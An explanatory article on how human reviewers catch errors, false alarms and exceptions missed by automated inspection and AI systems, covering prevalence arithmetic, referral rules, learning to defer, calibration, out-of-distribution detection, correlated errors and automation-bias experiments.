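# How people catch the errors and exceptions that automated systems miss

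## What a person reviewing an automated system is there to catch

Factories, hospitals and public offices use automated systems to sort large numbers of similar items, such as circuit boards, scans or benefit claims. The system checks each item, or case, for a target (a defect, a disease, a sign of fraud) and either flags the case or passes it as normal. These systems make mistakes, so the organisations that run them usually assign people to check the results. A reviewer checks individual cases, while an overseer is responsible for the system's operation as a whole and may also review cases. Both the practice and many of the arguments about whether it works are older than modern AI.

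On 31 October 2022 a student carried a knife more than nine inches long through an AI weapons scanner at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. The scanner, made by Evolv Technology, gave no alert, and the student stabbed another student several times. The school district investigated and concluded that the scanner "was not designed to detect knives", although Evolv's press releases had listed knives among the weapons it could detect. At other schools in the district that still used the scanners, students later got three more knives past them, and staff found each one after somebody reported it.

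The same equipment also erred in the other direction. The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) describes how, earlier that October, an officer carrying a service revolver walked through the Utica scanner twice without triggering an alert. Evolv told the district to raise the sensitivity to its highest setting, and the scanner then identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb.

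### Misses, false alarms and exceptions

The revolver was a miss: a case with the target in it that the system passed as normal. The lunch box was a false alarm, a normal case that the system flagged. An exception is a case outside what the makers built the system to handle, whether or not the system registers it as unusual. The knife was a miss from the school's point of view, since the school wanted weapons stopped at the door. If the district's conclusion is right, it was an exception as well. (The line is blurry here. In an earlier test that the BBC reported, the scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs, so it evidently reacted to the rest.)

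Ordinary misses and exceptions need different remedies. Operators can usually reduce ordinary misses by making the system more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. There may be no setting that helps with an exception. In a complaint over Evolv's advertising, the US consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleged that school officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing and got a 50% false alarm rate.

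*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, lists as a flawed assumption the idea that systems will recognise their own exceptions and pass them to a person. Automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own competence, and even one that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless its designers gave it a way to hand the case over. The paper gives the example of a welfare system processing a claim in which the income records conflict with the declared income. If the system is badly designed, it will not alert an official to the conflict, and its decision will look like any other.

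An automated system can miss a target because its sensors don't pick it up. AI gun-detection software gave no alarm during the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where the district had spent about $1 million on it, Amanda Musa reported for CNN. The district said the shooter was too far from the cameras. The maker, Omnilert, told WPLN News that the software had not malfunctioned. Both statements can be true, and a person employed to confirm the software's alerts would have had no alert to check.

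### Ten thousand circuit boards

How much a reviewer can catch depends heavily on arithmetic that people tend to get wrong. Suppose a factory's inspection system checks 10,000 circuit boards, of which 100 are defective. Prevalence, the share of cases that contain the target, is 1%. The system's sensitivity, the share of defective boards it flags, is 90%, so it flags 90 and misses 10. Its specificity, the share of good boards it passes, is 95%, so it passes 9,405 of the 9,900 good boards and wrongly flags 495.

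| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged boards, about 1 in 6.5, have anything wrong with them. Good boards outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate on the good boards produces far more flags than a 90% success rate on the bad ones. As a formula:

share of flags that are real = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

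The share of positive results that are correct, called the positive predictive value or precision, is 0.009 ÷ 0.0585 here, or about 15%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it changes with prevalence.

The same effect occurs in hospitals. In *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) describe a detector for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs that European and US regulators have cleared. With 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 63% of its flags are false alarms in a hospital where 3% of scans show such a clot. Klontzas and colleagues note that companies' studies for regulatory approval commonly use a prevalence of around 50%, mainly to keep sample sizes manageable. At that prevalence, about 95% of the factory system's flags would be correct. A manager who had read only the approval study would expect a much smaller share of false alarms than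 the reviewer would see in practice.

When the target is even rarer, nearly all the flags can be false. The Intercept cites internal records showing that Evolv scanners in one Maryland school district raised 250 false alarms for every real hit.

"False alarm rate" can mean either the share of normal cases that the system flags (5% in the factory) or the share of flags that are wrong (85% in the factory). The FTC did not specify which it meant by its 50% figure for Utica. Overall accuracy is a worse guide. The factory's system gets 9,495 of 10,000 boards right, about 95%, while a system that passed every board without inspecting any would score 99%.

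Checking the flagged boards and checking the passed boards are different jobs. If a careful look takes one minute per board, checking all the flagged boards takes just under ten hours and turns up a real defect every six or seven minutes. The reviewer spends most of that time clearing false alarms. Checking all the passed boards takes about 157 hours, and even a perfect inspector would find at most ten defects, or one in roughly 940 boards (one every sixteen hours). People get worse at detecting such rare defects the longer they keep looking, a decline called the "vigilance decrement".

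A reviewer who checks only the flagged boards catches none of the ten misses, and a summary statistic can easily hide this. The system made 505 errors, and a flawless reviewer of flagged boards corrects 495 of them. The catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, is then 98%, even though all ten defective boards that the system passed still went to customers.

### Where the person sits

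The arrangement that looks most thorough is to have a person approve every output. The reviewer sees all 10,000 boards with the machine's verdicts and can, in principle, correct any of the 505 errors. But this is also where approval most easily becomes a habit. The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 began using a tool to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. Where this bias is strong, requiring a person to approve everything can add little beyond a formal sign-off.

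Having people review only the flagged cases is cheaper. ZeroEyes, a company that searches camera feeds for guns, sends each alert to staff in an operations centre, who confirm there is a gun before anyone calls the school or the police. The company says the whole sequence takes three to five seconds. This suits a system whose main fault is false alarms, but the reviewers don't see the cases the system misses. In the factory, the person and the machine together can catch at most 90 of the 100 defective boards, and every real defect that the reviewer mistakenly clears lowers that number.

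A third kind of reviewer, such as a control-room operator or the driver of a semi-autonomous car, monitors a running process instead of a queue of cases and steps in when it goes wrong. This reviewer can catch conditions that nobody designed the system for, if there is time to react. But they mostly can't see individual misses, and even a serious failure can look mild. If the factory's system lost its ability to tell bad boards from good ones and flagged 5% of all boards, a person watching the totals would see about 500 flags per 10,000 boards instead of 585.

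Auditing samples means checking a portion of the decisions afterwards. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests a defined sampling rate, for example 10% of the logs, drawn from both positive and negative outcomes. The negative outcomes must be included for an audit to find misses. A random 10% of the factory's passed boards is about 940 boards, containing one miss on average. Even a perfect auditor would have roughly a 35% chance of finding nothing, because the sample might contain none of the ten misses. An audit of this size can help estimate how well the system is doing over many batches, but it is a poor way to stop a particular bad board.

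Organisations often combine these. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding on head CT scans. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review the flags and make the urgent decisions, a senior radiologist audits those decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the AI's performance. The senior radiologist and the safety officer can change how the hospital uses the system, but usually too late to help the patient whose scan it got wrong.

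### Bainbridge's ironies

All of these arrangements rest on an assumption that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge attacked in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where computers had taken over routine control and people remained to deal with abnormal conditions.

The designer regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, including the hardest situations. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, since nobody selected them to suit what people do well.

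Taking over in such a situation requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can adjust a process with a few well-timed actions, but after a long spell of watching a computer do the work, the same operator may overshoot and send the process swinging around the target, as a novice would. By the time the operator takes over, something has already gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual.

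Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. People build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators who step in suddenly also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get that feel.

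Bainbridge wrote that a person who only watches the computer, and calls for help if it errs, has "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better and faster than a person can, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, using the judgement that the company had decided was not good enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) applies the same point to AI, and describes the situation as typical in parts of medical diagnosis.

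The point about hands-on control mostly doesn't apply to someone checking circuit boards, because a board doesn't need an immediate response. The point about practice applies only in part. An inspector who used to examine all 10,000 boards saw 100 defects. A reviewer of flagged boards sees 90 of them in a small fraction of the time, which is if anything better training, but never sees the other ten. If those ten share some unusual fault, nobody at the review desk learns what it looks like. The argument is strongest for exceptions and for people who monitor a process that rarely fails.

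Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention should not go into production until its owners have fixed it. But Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the largest investment in training people. If an organisation follows the EDPS's rule, its reviewers will get little practice on the job, so it will have to provide that practice some other way.

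### Two yardsticks

A checker who is less accurate than the machine can still improve on it if the checker's mistakes fall on different cases and the checker knows when to defer. The "impossible task" argument is therefore not decisive, because it assumes the checker must be better than the machine. Two comparisons test whether people manage this in practice. The person and machine together should beat the machine alone; otherwise the review adds cost without improving accuracy. They should also do at least as well as the person alone, or the organisation would have been better off without the machine.

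*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. Most involved choosing among fixed options, which is close to what a reviewer does. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the analysis for generative AI with 420 almost entirely different papers and finds the same pattern. The combination beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.35 in the 171 results that allowed that second comparison.

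In the 2024 data, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design and the same level of AI accuracy for different tasks. In sorting images of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

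This is worrying for review, since organisations tend to automate the tasks that machines do better. But the evidence mostly concerns people who approve every output, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 data, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Much less of it concerns people who see only flagged cases or audit a sample. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so an average is a poor predictor for any one factory or clinic.

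When defects are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure for comparing the reviewer and machine together with either one alone. The flawless reviewer of flagged boards removes all 495 false alarms, so the pair clearly beats the machine alone. But suppose an inspector working unaided through all 10,000 boards would have found 95 of the 100 defects. The pair finds only 90, and checking the flagged boards more carefully won't close that gap. The factory has to decide what a missed defect costs compared with a false alarm, and if misses are expensive, it has to have a person check some of the passed boards too.

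## Finding the system's errors and choosing which cases a person sees

A factory that has someone check passed boards still has to choose which of the 9,415 to check. The choice depends on where the system makes its mistakes. An overall sensitivity of 90% is little help, because it averages over kinds of defect that the system may detect at very different rates.

### The error profile

An error profile groups the system's mistakes by kind of case and records how confident the system was when it made them. To build one, an overseer needs cases whose true status is known from a source other than the system, such as an electrical test, a second inspector or a patient's later diagnosis. Suppose the factory builds an error profile for its 100 defective boards. The system gives every board a score, its estimate of the chance that the board is defective, and flags the boards above a cutoff.

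| Defect | Boards with it | Missed | Scores of the missed boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misplaced part | 60 | 2 | Just under the cutoff |
| Bad solder joint | 35 | 4 | Just under the cutoff |
| Cracked chip from a new supplier | 5 | 4 | Same as good boards |
| Total | 100 | 10 | |

Sensitivity is 97% for the misplaced parts, 89% for the solder joints and 20% for the cracked chips. A slightly lower cutoff would have caught the six borderline misses. The cracked chips are exceptions because the maker trained the system before the factory began buying from that supplier. The system gives cracked chips much the same scores as sound ones.

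In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues found this kind of unevenness in an algorithm that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage from high blood sugar. Its error rate averaged about 4%, but it made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs and far more than the average on a small group. For a system that works in many steps, the profile can also record where each error entered and which check could have caught it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues did this for 95 failed runs of AI agents.

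### Looking for misses among the passed cases

The factory cannot build such a profile from the reviewer's log of flagged boards. The log lists 90 real defects and 495 false alarms, and it would be the same if the system had missed 100 defective boards instead of ten. If the factory then retrains the system on the confirmed defects, the training data will include many examples of misplaced parts but only one cracked chip.

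So someone has to check passed boards, and the obvious way to choose them is at random. A random sample of 500, which takes a little over eight hours to check, has about a 58% chance of containing none of the ten misses. (Each miss has a 500 in 9,415 chance of being drawn, so the chance of drawing none is roughly (1 − 500/9,415)¹⁰.) Finding no misses is also weak evidence that the system is working well. If the system had missed 55 boards, which would make its sensitivity 62%, a sample of 500 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten misses, the factory would need to check about 2,440 boards, which takes around forty hours.

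Targeted sampling checks the cases that are most likely to be errors. If the six borderline misses are all among the 500 passed boards with the highest scores, a perfect inspector who checks those 500 will find all six, compared with an average of 0.5 in a random 500. The algorithm in Raghu and colleagues' study is a good candidate for this approach, because checking the 40% of photographs on which it made no errors would have found nothing.

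But the targeted sample contains none of the cracked chips. It includes mistakes that can be found from the system's own score, but it can't be used to estimate how many others there are. An inspector who already suspected the new supplier could pull every board with one of its chips, but random sampling is one of the few ways to form that suspicion in the first place.

Combining targeted and random checks is probably sensible. The factory could check the 500 highest-scoring passed boards and a random 500 of the remaining 8,915. Each miss found in the random sample would then represent about 18 among those 8,915, giving an unbiased but very rough estimate of how many misses the targeted check leaves out. In any one batch, the random sample has a 79% chance of containing no cracked chip. Over ten batches with the same fault, the chance of never seeing one falls to about 10%. A small random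 sample is therefore useful mainly when the factory repeats it across batches and combines the results.

### The referral rule

Sampling shows how the system errs. Referral decides, case by case, whether a person looks before the result takes effect. The standard rule comes from comparing two expected costs. If the machine's answer stands, the expected cost is the machine's chance of error on that case times the cost of an error. If the case goes to a reviewer, the expected cost is the reviewer's chance of error times the cost of an error, plus the cost of the review. Referral is cheaper when

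machine's chance of error × cost of an error > reviewer's chance of error × cost of an error + cost of review

and dividing by the cost of an error gives

machine's chance of error > reviewer's chance of error + (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs $1 and an error costs $200, and the reviewer gets 2% of such cases wrong, the right-hand side is 2.5%. This is the referral threshold, so the machine's answer stands when its chance of error is lower.

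C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived an optimal rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. In this tradition, declining carries a fixed penalty, and the system answers only when its chance of error is below that penalty. Research on "learning to defer", which began with *Predict Responsibly* (2017), added the accuracy of whoever takes over to the calculation. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) showed that, to make the fewest errors overall, a system should refer a case only when its expected error is higher than the expert's. Their framework also allows for a penalty on each referral, which gives the rule above.

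Which cases to refer depends on how accurate the reviewer is, as well as the machine. The simplest policy, referring whatever the machine is least sure of, can send the reviewer cases that the machine handles better. On a blurred image, for example, the machine might have a 30% chance of error and the reviewer 35%, so the factory would pay for a review and get a less reliable answer. Taking the picture again would be a better use of the money. *MPD²-Router* (2026), which proposes a referral system for glaucoma screening, argues that in clinics, too, the system has to estimate whether the person who receives the case is likely to improve the outcome.

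The rule as written also treats every error as equally serious, which is rarely right. *CRS-Triage* (2026) notes that in emergency departments, underestimating a patient's urgency can delay urgent care, while overestimating it mainly uses up resources. The general form in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) accounts for such differences by comparing the expected loss from the machine's best answer with the loss from declining to answer.

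For the factory's passed boards, the version with unequal costs is easy to work out. Checking a passed board pays off only if the board is defective and the reviewer notices. Leaving aside good boards that the reviewer wrongly rejects, a check is worthwhile when

chance that the board is defective × share of such defects the reviewer catches × cost of a missed defect > cost of review

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the defective boards they check, each check costs $1, and each missed defect costs $200. The average board that the system passed has about a 0.1% chance of being defective, so checking it is worth 17 cents, less than the check costs. Among the 500 highest-scoring passed boards, the chance is 1.2% and a check is worth $1.92. The factory should therefore send those 500 to a person and only sample the rest. If a missed defect cost $2,000, as it might in a medical device, checking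 even the average passed board would be worth $1.70, and a person should look at most or all of them.

Raghu and colleagues tested how much dividing cases this way can reduce errors. On their retina photographs, doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%. The researchers predicted how much worse the doctors would do than the algorithm on each photograph. They gave the algorithm the photographs where its predicted advantage was greatest and divided the same total number of doctors' readings among the rest. The error rate fell to about 3.5%.

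Part of that gain came from giving each case to whichever side was better at it. The rest came from using the doctors' freed time to get more readings of each remaining photograph. A hospital that cut staff instead would lose that second part. The test reused grades that doctors had already given, so it doesn't show how doctors would behave if their queue contained only difficult cases.

### Training a system to defer

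The rule needs two numbers for every case, which a system can estimate separately. One model predicts the answer, another predicts whether the expert will be right, and the case goes to the machine or the expert, whichever is more likely to be correct. Mozannar and Sontag show how this separation can waste the machine's capacity to learn. Suppose there are two groups of cases, and the expert always gets the larger one right. The machine is a simple model that can only separate defective from good with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups. If engineers train the machine on its own, they get the line with the fewest errors overall, which fits neither group well. Training it together with the referral rule allows the system to leave the larger group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller one.

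Their method adds "defer" to the machine's list of possible answers. Training raises the score for "defer" on examples the expert got right. In use, the system refers a case to the expert when "defer" scores at least as high as every other answer.

This requires a record of the expert's judgements on a large set of cases with known answers, which many organisations don't have. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes such a record and also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same after deployment. A new chip supplier changes that mix. The experts also change, over years and even within a day.

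*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses changes in an expert's performance within a working session. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A fixed rule keeps sending such a radiologist the same kinds of case all day. The paper's system instead takes into account the time and the expert's recent record, and refers fewer cases to the expert when it expects them to do badly.

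In their main test, Mou and colleagues used simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people who had labelled small photographs. Adapting to the time raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over a fixed rule. The gains were similar when they replayed the three people's actual answers, but with 200 answers from each person, the smallest gain could have been chance.

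Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback on whether the expert had been right lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. An organisation whose reviewers tire predictably could perhaps get much of the benefit from a timetable. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system receives it only for the cases it refers. Once it stops referring cases, it gets no evidence of whether the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending occasional cases to check. They also warn that letting the system take over from a tired expert removes human oversight, which is harmful if the system is wrong.

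### When the confidence score is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the machine's stated chance of error is about right. If a system is calibrated, about 2% of the cases it gives a 2% chance of being defective are defective. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 passed boards a 0.1% chance when the true figure is 2%. If a missed defect costs $200, the threshold for checking a passed board is 0.625%, so the rule refers none of them, and about 20 defective boards go out when the system's estimate implied one. *CRS-Triage* warns that even accurate models can be overconfident when the data are incomplete or have shifted since training, which is when an organisation most needs the referral rule to work.

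If the scores are wrong but in the right order, the overseer can correct them by comparing the stated chances with the actual rates in a labelled sample, so that "0.1%" becomes "2%". This doesn't help when right and wrong answers have the same score. The boards with the four cracked chips score the same as good boards, so to catch half of them by lowering the referral threshold, the factory would have to check about half of all the boards it passes.

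Two systems can therefore be equally accurate but differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested the effect of this difference by giving people advice from several AIs that were all 66% accurate. The better an AI's confidence tracked its correctness, the more often the person and AI did better together than either did alone, and the larger the gain. An organisation choosing between two inspection systems should ask for figures on both qualities, and might reasonably pick the slightly less accurate system if its mistakes are easier to find.

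### Inputs the system was not built for

Another way to catch exceptions is out-of-distribution detection, in which a separate detector checks whether a case resembles the training data. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, based on the main model's confidence, on patterns inside the model or on a second model, and the system refers any input that scores above a cutoff to a person. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives an example of obvious exceptions: software for photographs of the retina can receive pictures of the outside of the eye or even chest X-rays by mistake.

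Detectors can do very well on obvious exceptions. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy in telling brain MRI scans from other images. But the test had only 100 images, and the half that weren't brain MRI scans included ordinary photographs. It included no brain CT scans or faulty MRI scans, which are harder to tell from normal input and more likely to turn up in a hospital's scan queue.

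Detection methods do much worse on harder tests. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried 40 methods on skin photographs containing ink marks or colour charts, which were absent from the skin-cancer classifier's training data. Most methods detected marks close in colour to the lesions the classifier looks for, such as red marks, better than black or green ones. The pattern held when the researchers recoloured the charts by computer, so it did not depend on which photographs happened to contain which charts. Missing these marks matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on images with black ink and by 20 on images with purple ink.

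The pattern also held for factory parts. On images of metal nuts, one widely used method ranked a nut with ink in a similar colour above an ordinary nut 71% of the time. This fell to 37%, worse than guessing, for ink in a dissimilar colour. Only 16 images of nuts had ink, so the exact figures are uncertain. Methods that rely on the classifier's confidence were less affected by a change of colour, but most detected colour charts poorly whatever their colour. Training the classifier on images with randomly altered colours did not reliably help, but removing the colour-sensitive part of its internal patterns narrowed the gap for several methods.

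Even a good detector can raise many false alerts that people have to check. If 20 boards in 10,000 are exceptions, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly alerting on 2% of ordinary boards, it raises about 216 alerts, of which 16 are real. Finding the cracked chips may justify the extra checking, but the factory should plan for that work. An unfamiliarity detector is best used as a cheap filter for gross errors, since a clean result is only weak evidence that there are no subtle ones.

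### Shared blind spots

Anthony and colleagues named their effect after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Later research found that people notice an unexpected object more readily if it resembles what they are attending to. A person would probably spot ink on a skin photograph at once, so people don't share that weakness with the machine. But a reviewer who tends to miss the same things as the machine will add much less than their general skill suggests.

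Suppose a reviewer examines every board, including the ten defective boards the machine missed. A reviewer who catches 80% of those ten lets two through, while one who catches 30% lets seven through. Yet both reviewers could find 80 of the 100 defective boards in a test without the machine's help. The first would find 72 of the 90 that the machine also finds, plus eight that it misses. The second would find 77 of the 90, plus three that it misses.

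The overlap has a simple formula, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*. If *m* is the machine's error rate, *r* the reviewer's and ρ the correlation between their errors, then

share of cases that both get wrong = *m* × *r* + ρ × √(*m*(1 − *m*) × *r*(1 − *r*))

For the defective boards, *m* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.2. With no correlation, both miss 2% of them, as happened with the first reviewer. The second reviewer's 7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42.

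Correlations of about this size occur in practice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the counts from a study in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel growths, first alone and then with a real AI tool. Working alone, the endoscopists were wrong on 14% of readings where the AI was right and on 48% of readings where it was wrong, which is a correlation of about 0.36 between their errors and the AI's. They had not yet seen the AI's answers, so those answers cannot have misled them. The most likely explanation is that some clips are hard for both endoscopists and the AI.

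A second machine may be an even worse check than a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared groups of three human raters with two language models of similar accuracy. The two models' errors were more correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's errors (0.41).

In forecasting, too, people's errors tend to be correlated with those of language models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tried prompting the models to think differently from people, for example by predicting and correcting human mistakes or by arguing the opposite view, but this did not reliably remove the correlation.

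Agreement between a person and a machine is also misleading when their information overlaps. The theoretical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) assumes that people treat the machine's view as more independent of their own than it is. In that model, the two together can outperform the better of them only if their information does not overlap too much. The practical remedy is to give the reviewer information the machine lacks. A reviewer who looks at the same photograph of a circuit board as the machine will tend to miss the same cracked chip, but one who has an electrical test result may catch it. Before relying on any reviewer, an overseer should measure what share of the machine's known misses the reviewer catches, since a reviewer who is accurate on ordinary cases may still catch few of them.

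### When people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence on whether people correct machines' mistakes is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, with experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and machines working together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07, so a loss is well established for the kinds of experiment that researchers chose to run.

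The gain where people were better alone averaged 0.46 standard deviations, and the loss where the AI was better averaged 0.54. There was a loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, and a gain of 0.19 on open-ended tasks such as creating text or images. The gain on open-ended tasks was based on only 34 results, and its margin of error included zero.

Campagner and colleagues explain such averages using seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. If clinicians always keep an answer that the AI agrees with, any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where the two disagree. The final decisions are more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's only if clinicians are right more often than wrong both when they switch to the AI's answer and when they keep their own instead.

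In four of the seven studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the two together were no more accurate than the AI alone. The clinicians overruled the AI, but badly. In a study of knee scans, clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. In the bowel study, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times, and accuracy with the AI's help was 80%, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone. In all three studies with a gain, the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and one of the three with a gain used only 12 X-ray images, so the studies' agreement with the meta-analysis is more persuasive than any single result.

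Referral divides the cases between person and machine, but few experiments have tested dividing the work. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, which could easily have been chance. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did better, but this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, so the division may not have been the cause. The update also excludes the simple classifiers that many inspection systems use.

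It is hard to tell whether the person or the AI is right on a particular case. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%. Always choosing whichever was right when they differed would have scored more than ten points above either, but the methods actually used to choose between their answers scored little higher overall than the better of the two.

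## Why reviewers accept wrong output and overrule right output

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer can err by accepting it when it is wrong or by replacing it when it is right (a wrongful override). Researchers have studied wrongly accepted answers much more, and the usual advice to reviewers is to trust the machine less. That advice can make the results worse when the reviewer is less accurate than the machine.

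### Omission and commission errors

Psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s found that people go along with a machine's mistakes in two ways. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an inspector at the factory checks a board and misses a cracked chip because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong warning or recommendation, as when an inspector scraps a sound board because the system flagged it.

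Commission errors are easier to guard against because the flag shows the inspector which board to examine. To avoid omission errors, the inspector has to keep looking carefully at boards the system has not flagged.

Researchers also use two names for the underlying tendency. Automation bias means relying on the machine instead of checking when making a decision, while complacency means monitoring the machine's work too rarely to notice when it fails. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, treat the terms as interchangeable and note that researchers disagree about whether they are distinct. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, because an inspector who passes a bad board may not have looked properly, or may have looked and believed the machine anyway.

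### The first experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. In the main version, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed low or stayed high throughout for some people, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

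After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were steadily poor and others steadily good, so a system may not need to be excellent for people to stop watching it. In this experiment, complacency appeared only when people had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

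This left open whether people would have missed the same events without automation. An experiment that Linda Skitka published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999 settled the question. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. The flights included 100 events that required a response.

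Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it made a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

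Even so, the students with the aid did better overall:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses and cost them about six. If people's behaviour stayed the same, the aid would stop being worth having once it was wrong on about 20% of events. (This is a rough figure. Students without the aid got almost all of the 12 right but only 82% of the other 88, so the 12 were probably easier, or the scoring was more lenient.)

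The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, so correcting people's beliefs about a system's accuracy may do little to make them check it.

### Why people go along with the machine

The simplest explanation is that skipping checks saves effort. Most checks confirm that the machine was right, so checking feels like wasted work. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that found people overtrust a machine more when its output is harder to verify. Some people also seem to hand over responsibility along with the work. In Skitka's experiment, the more strongly students agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, the more errors they made, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors.

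Parasuraman and colleagues found that competing tasks draw people's attention away from the machine. Romeo and Conti report that automation bias also appears when people have only one task, if it is demanding enough.

Anchoring is a different mechanism. People who see an answer first tend to start from it, adjust too little and look for evidence that supports it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first.

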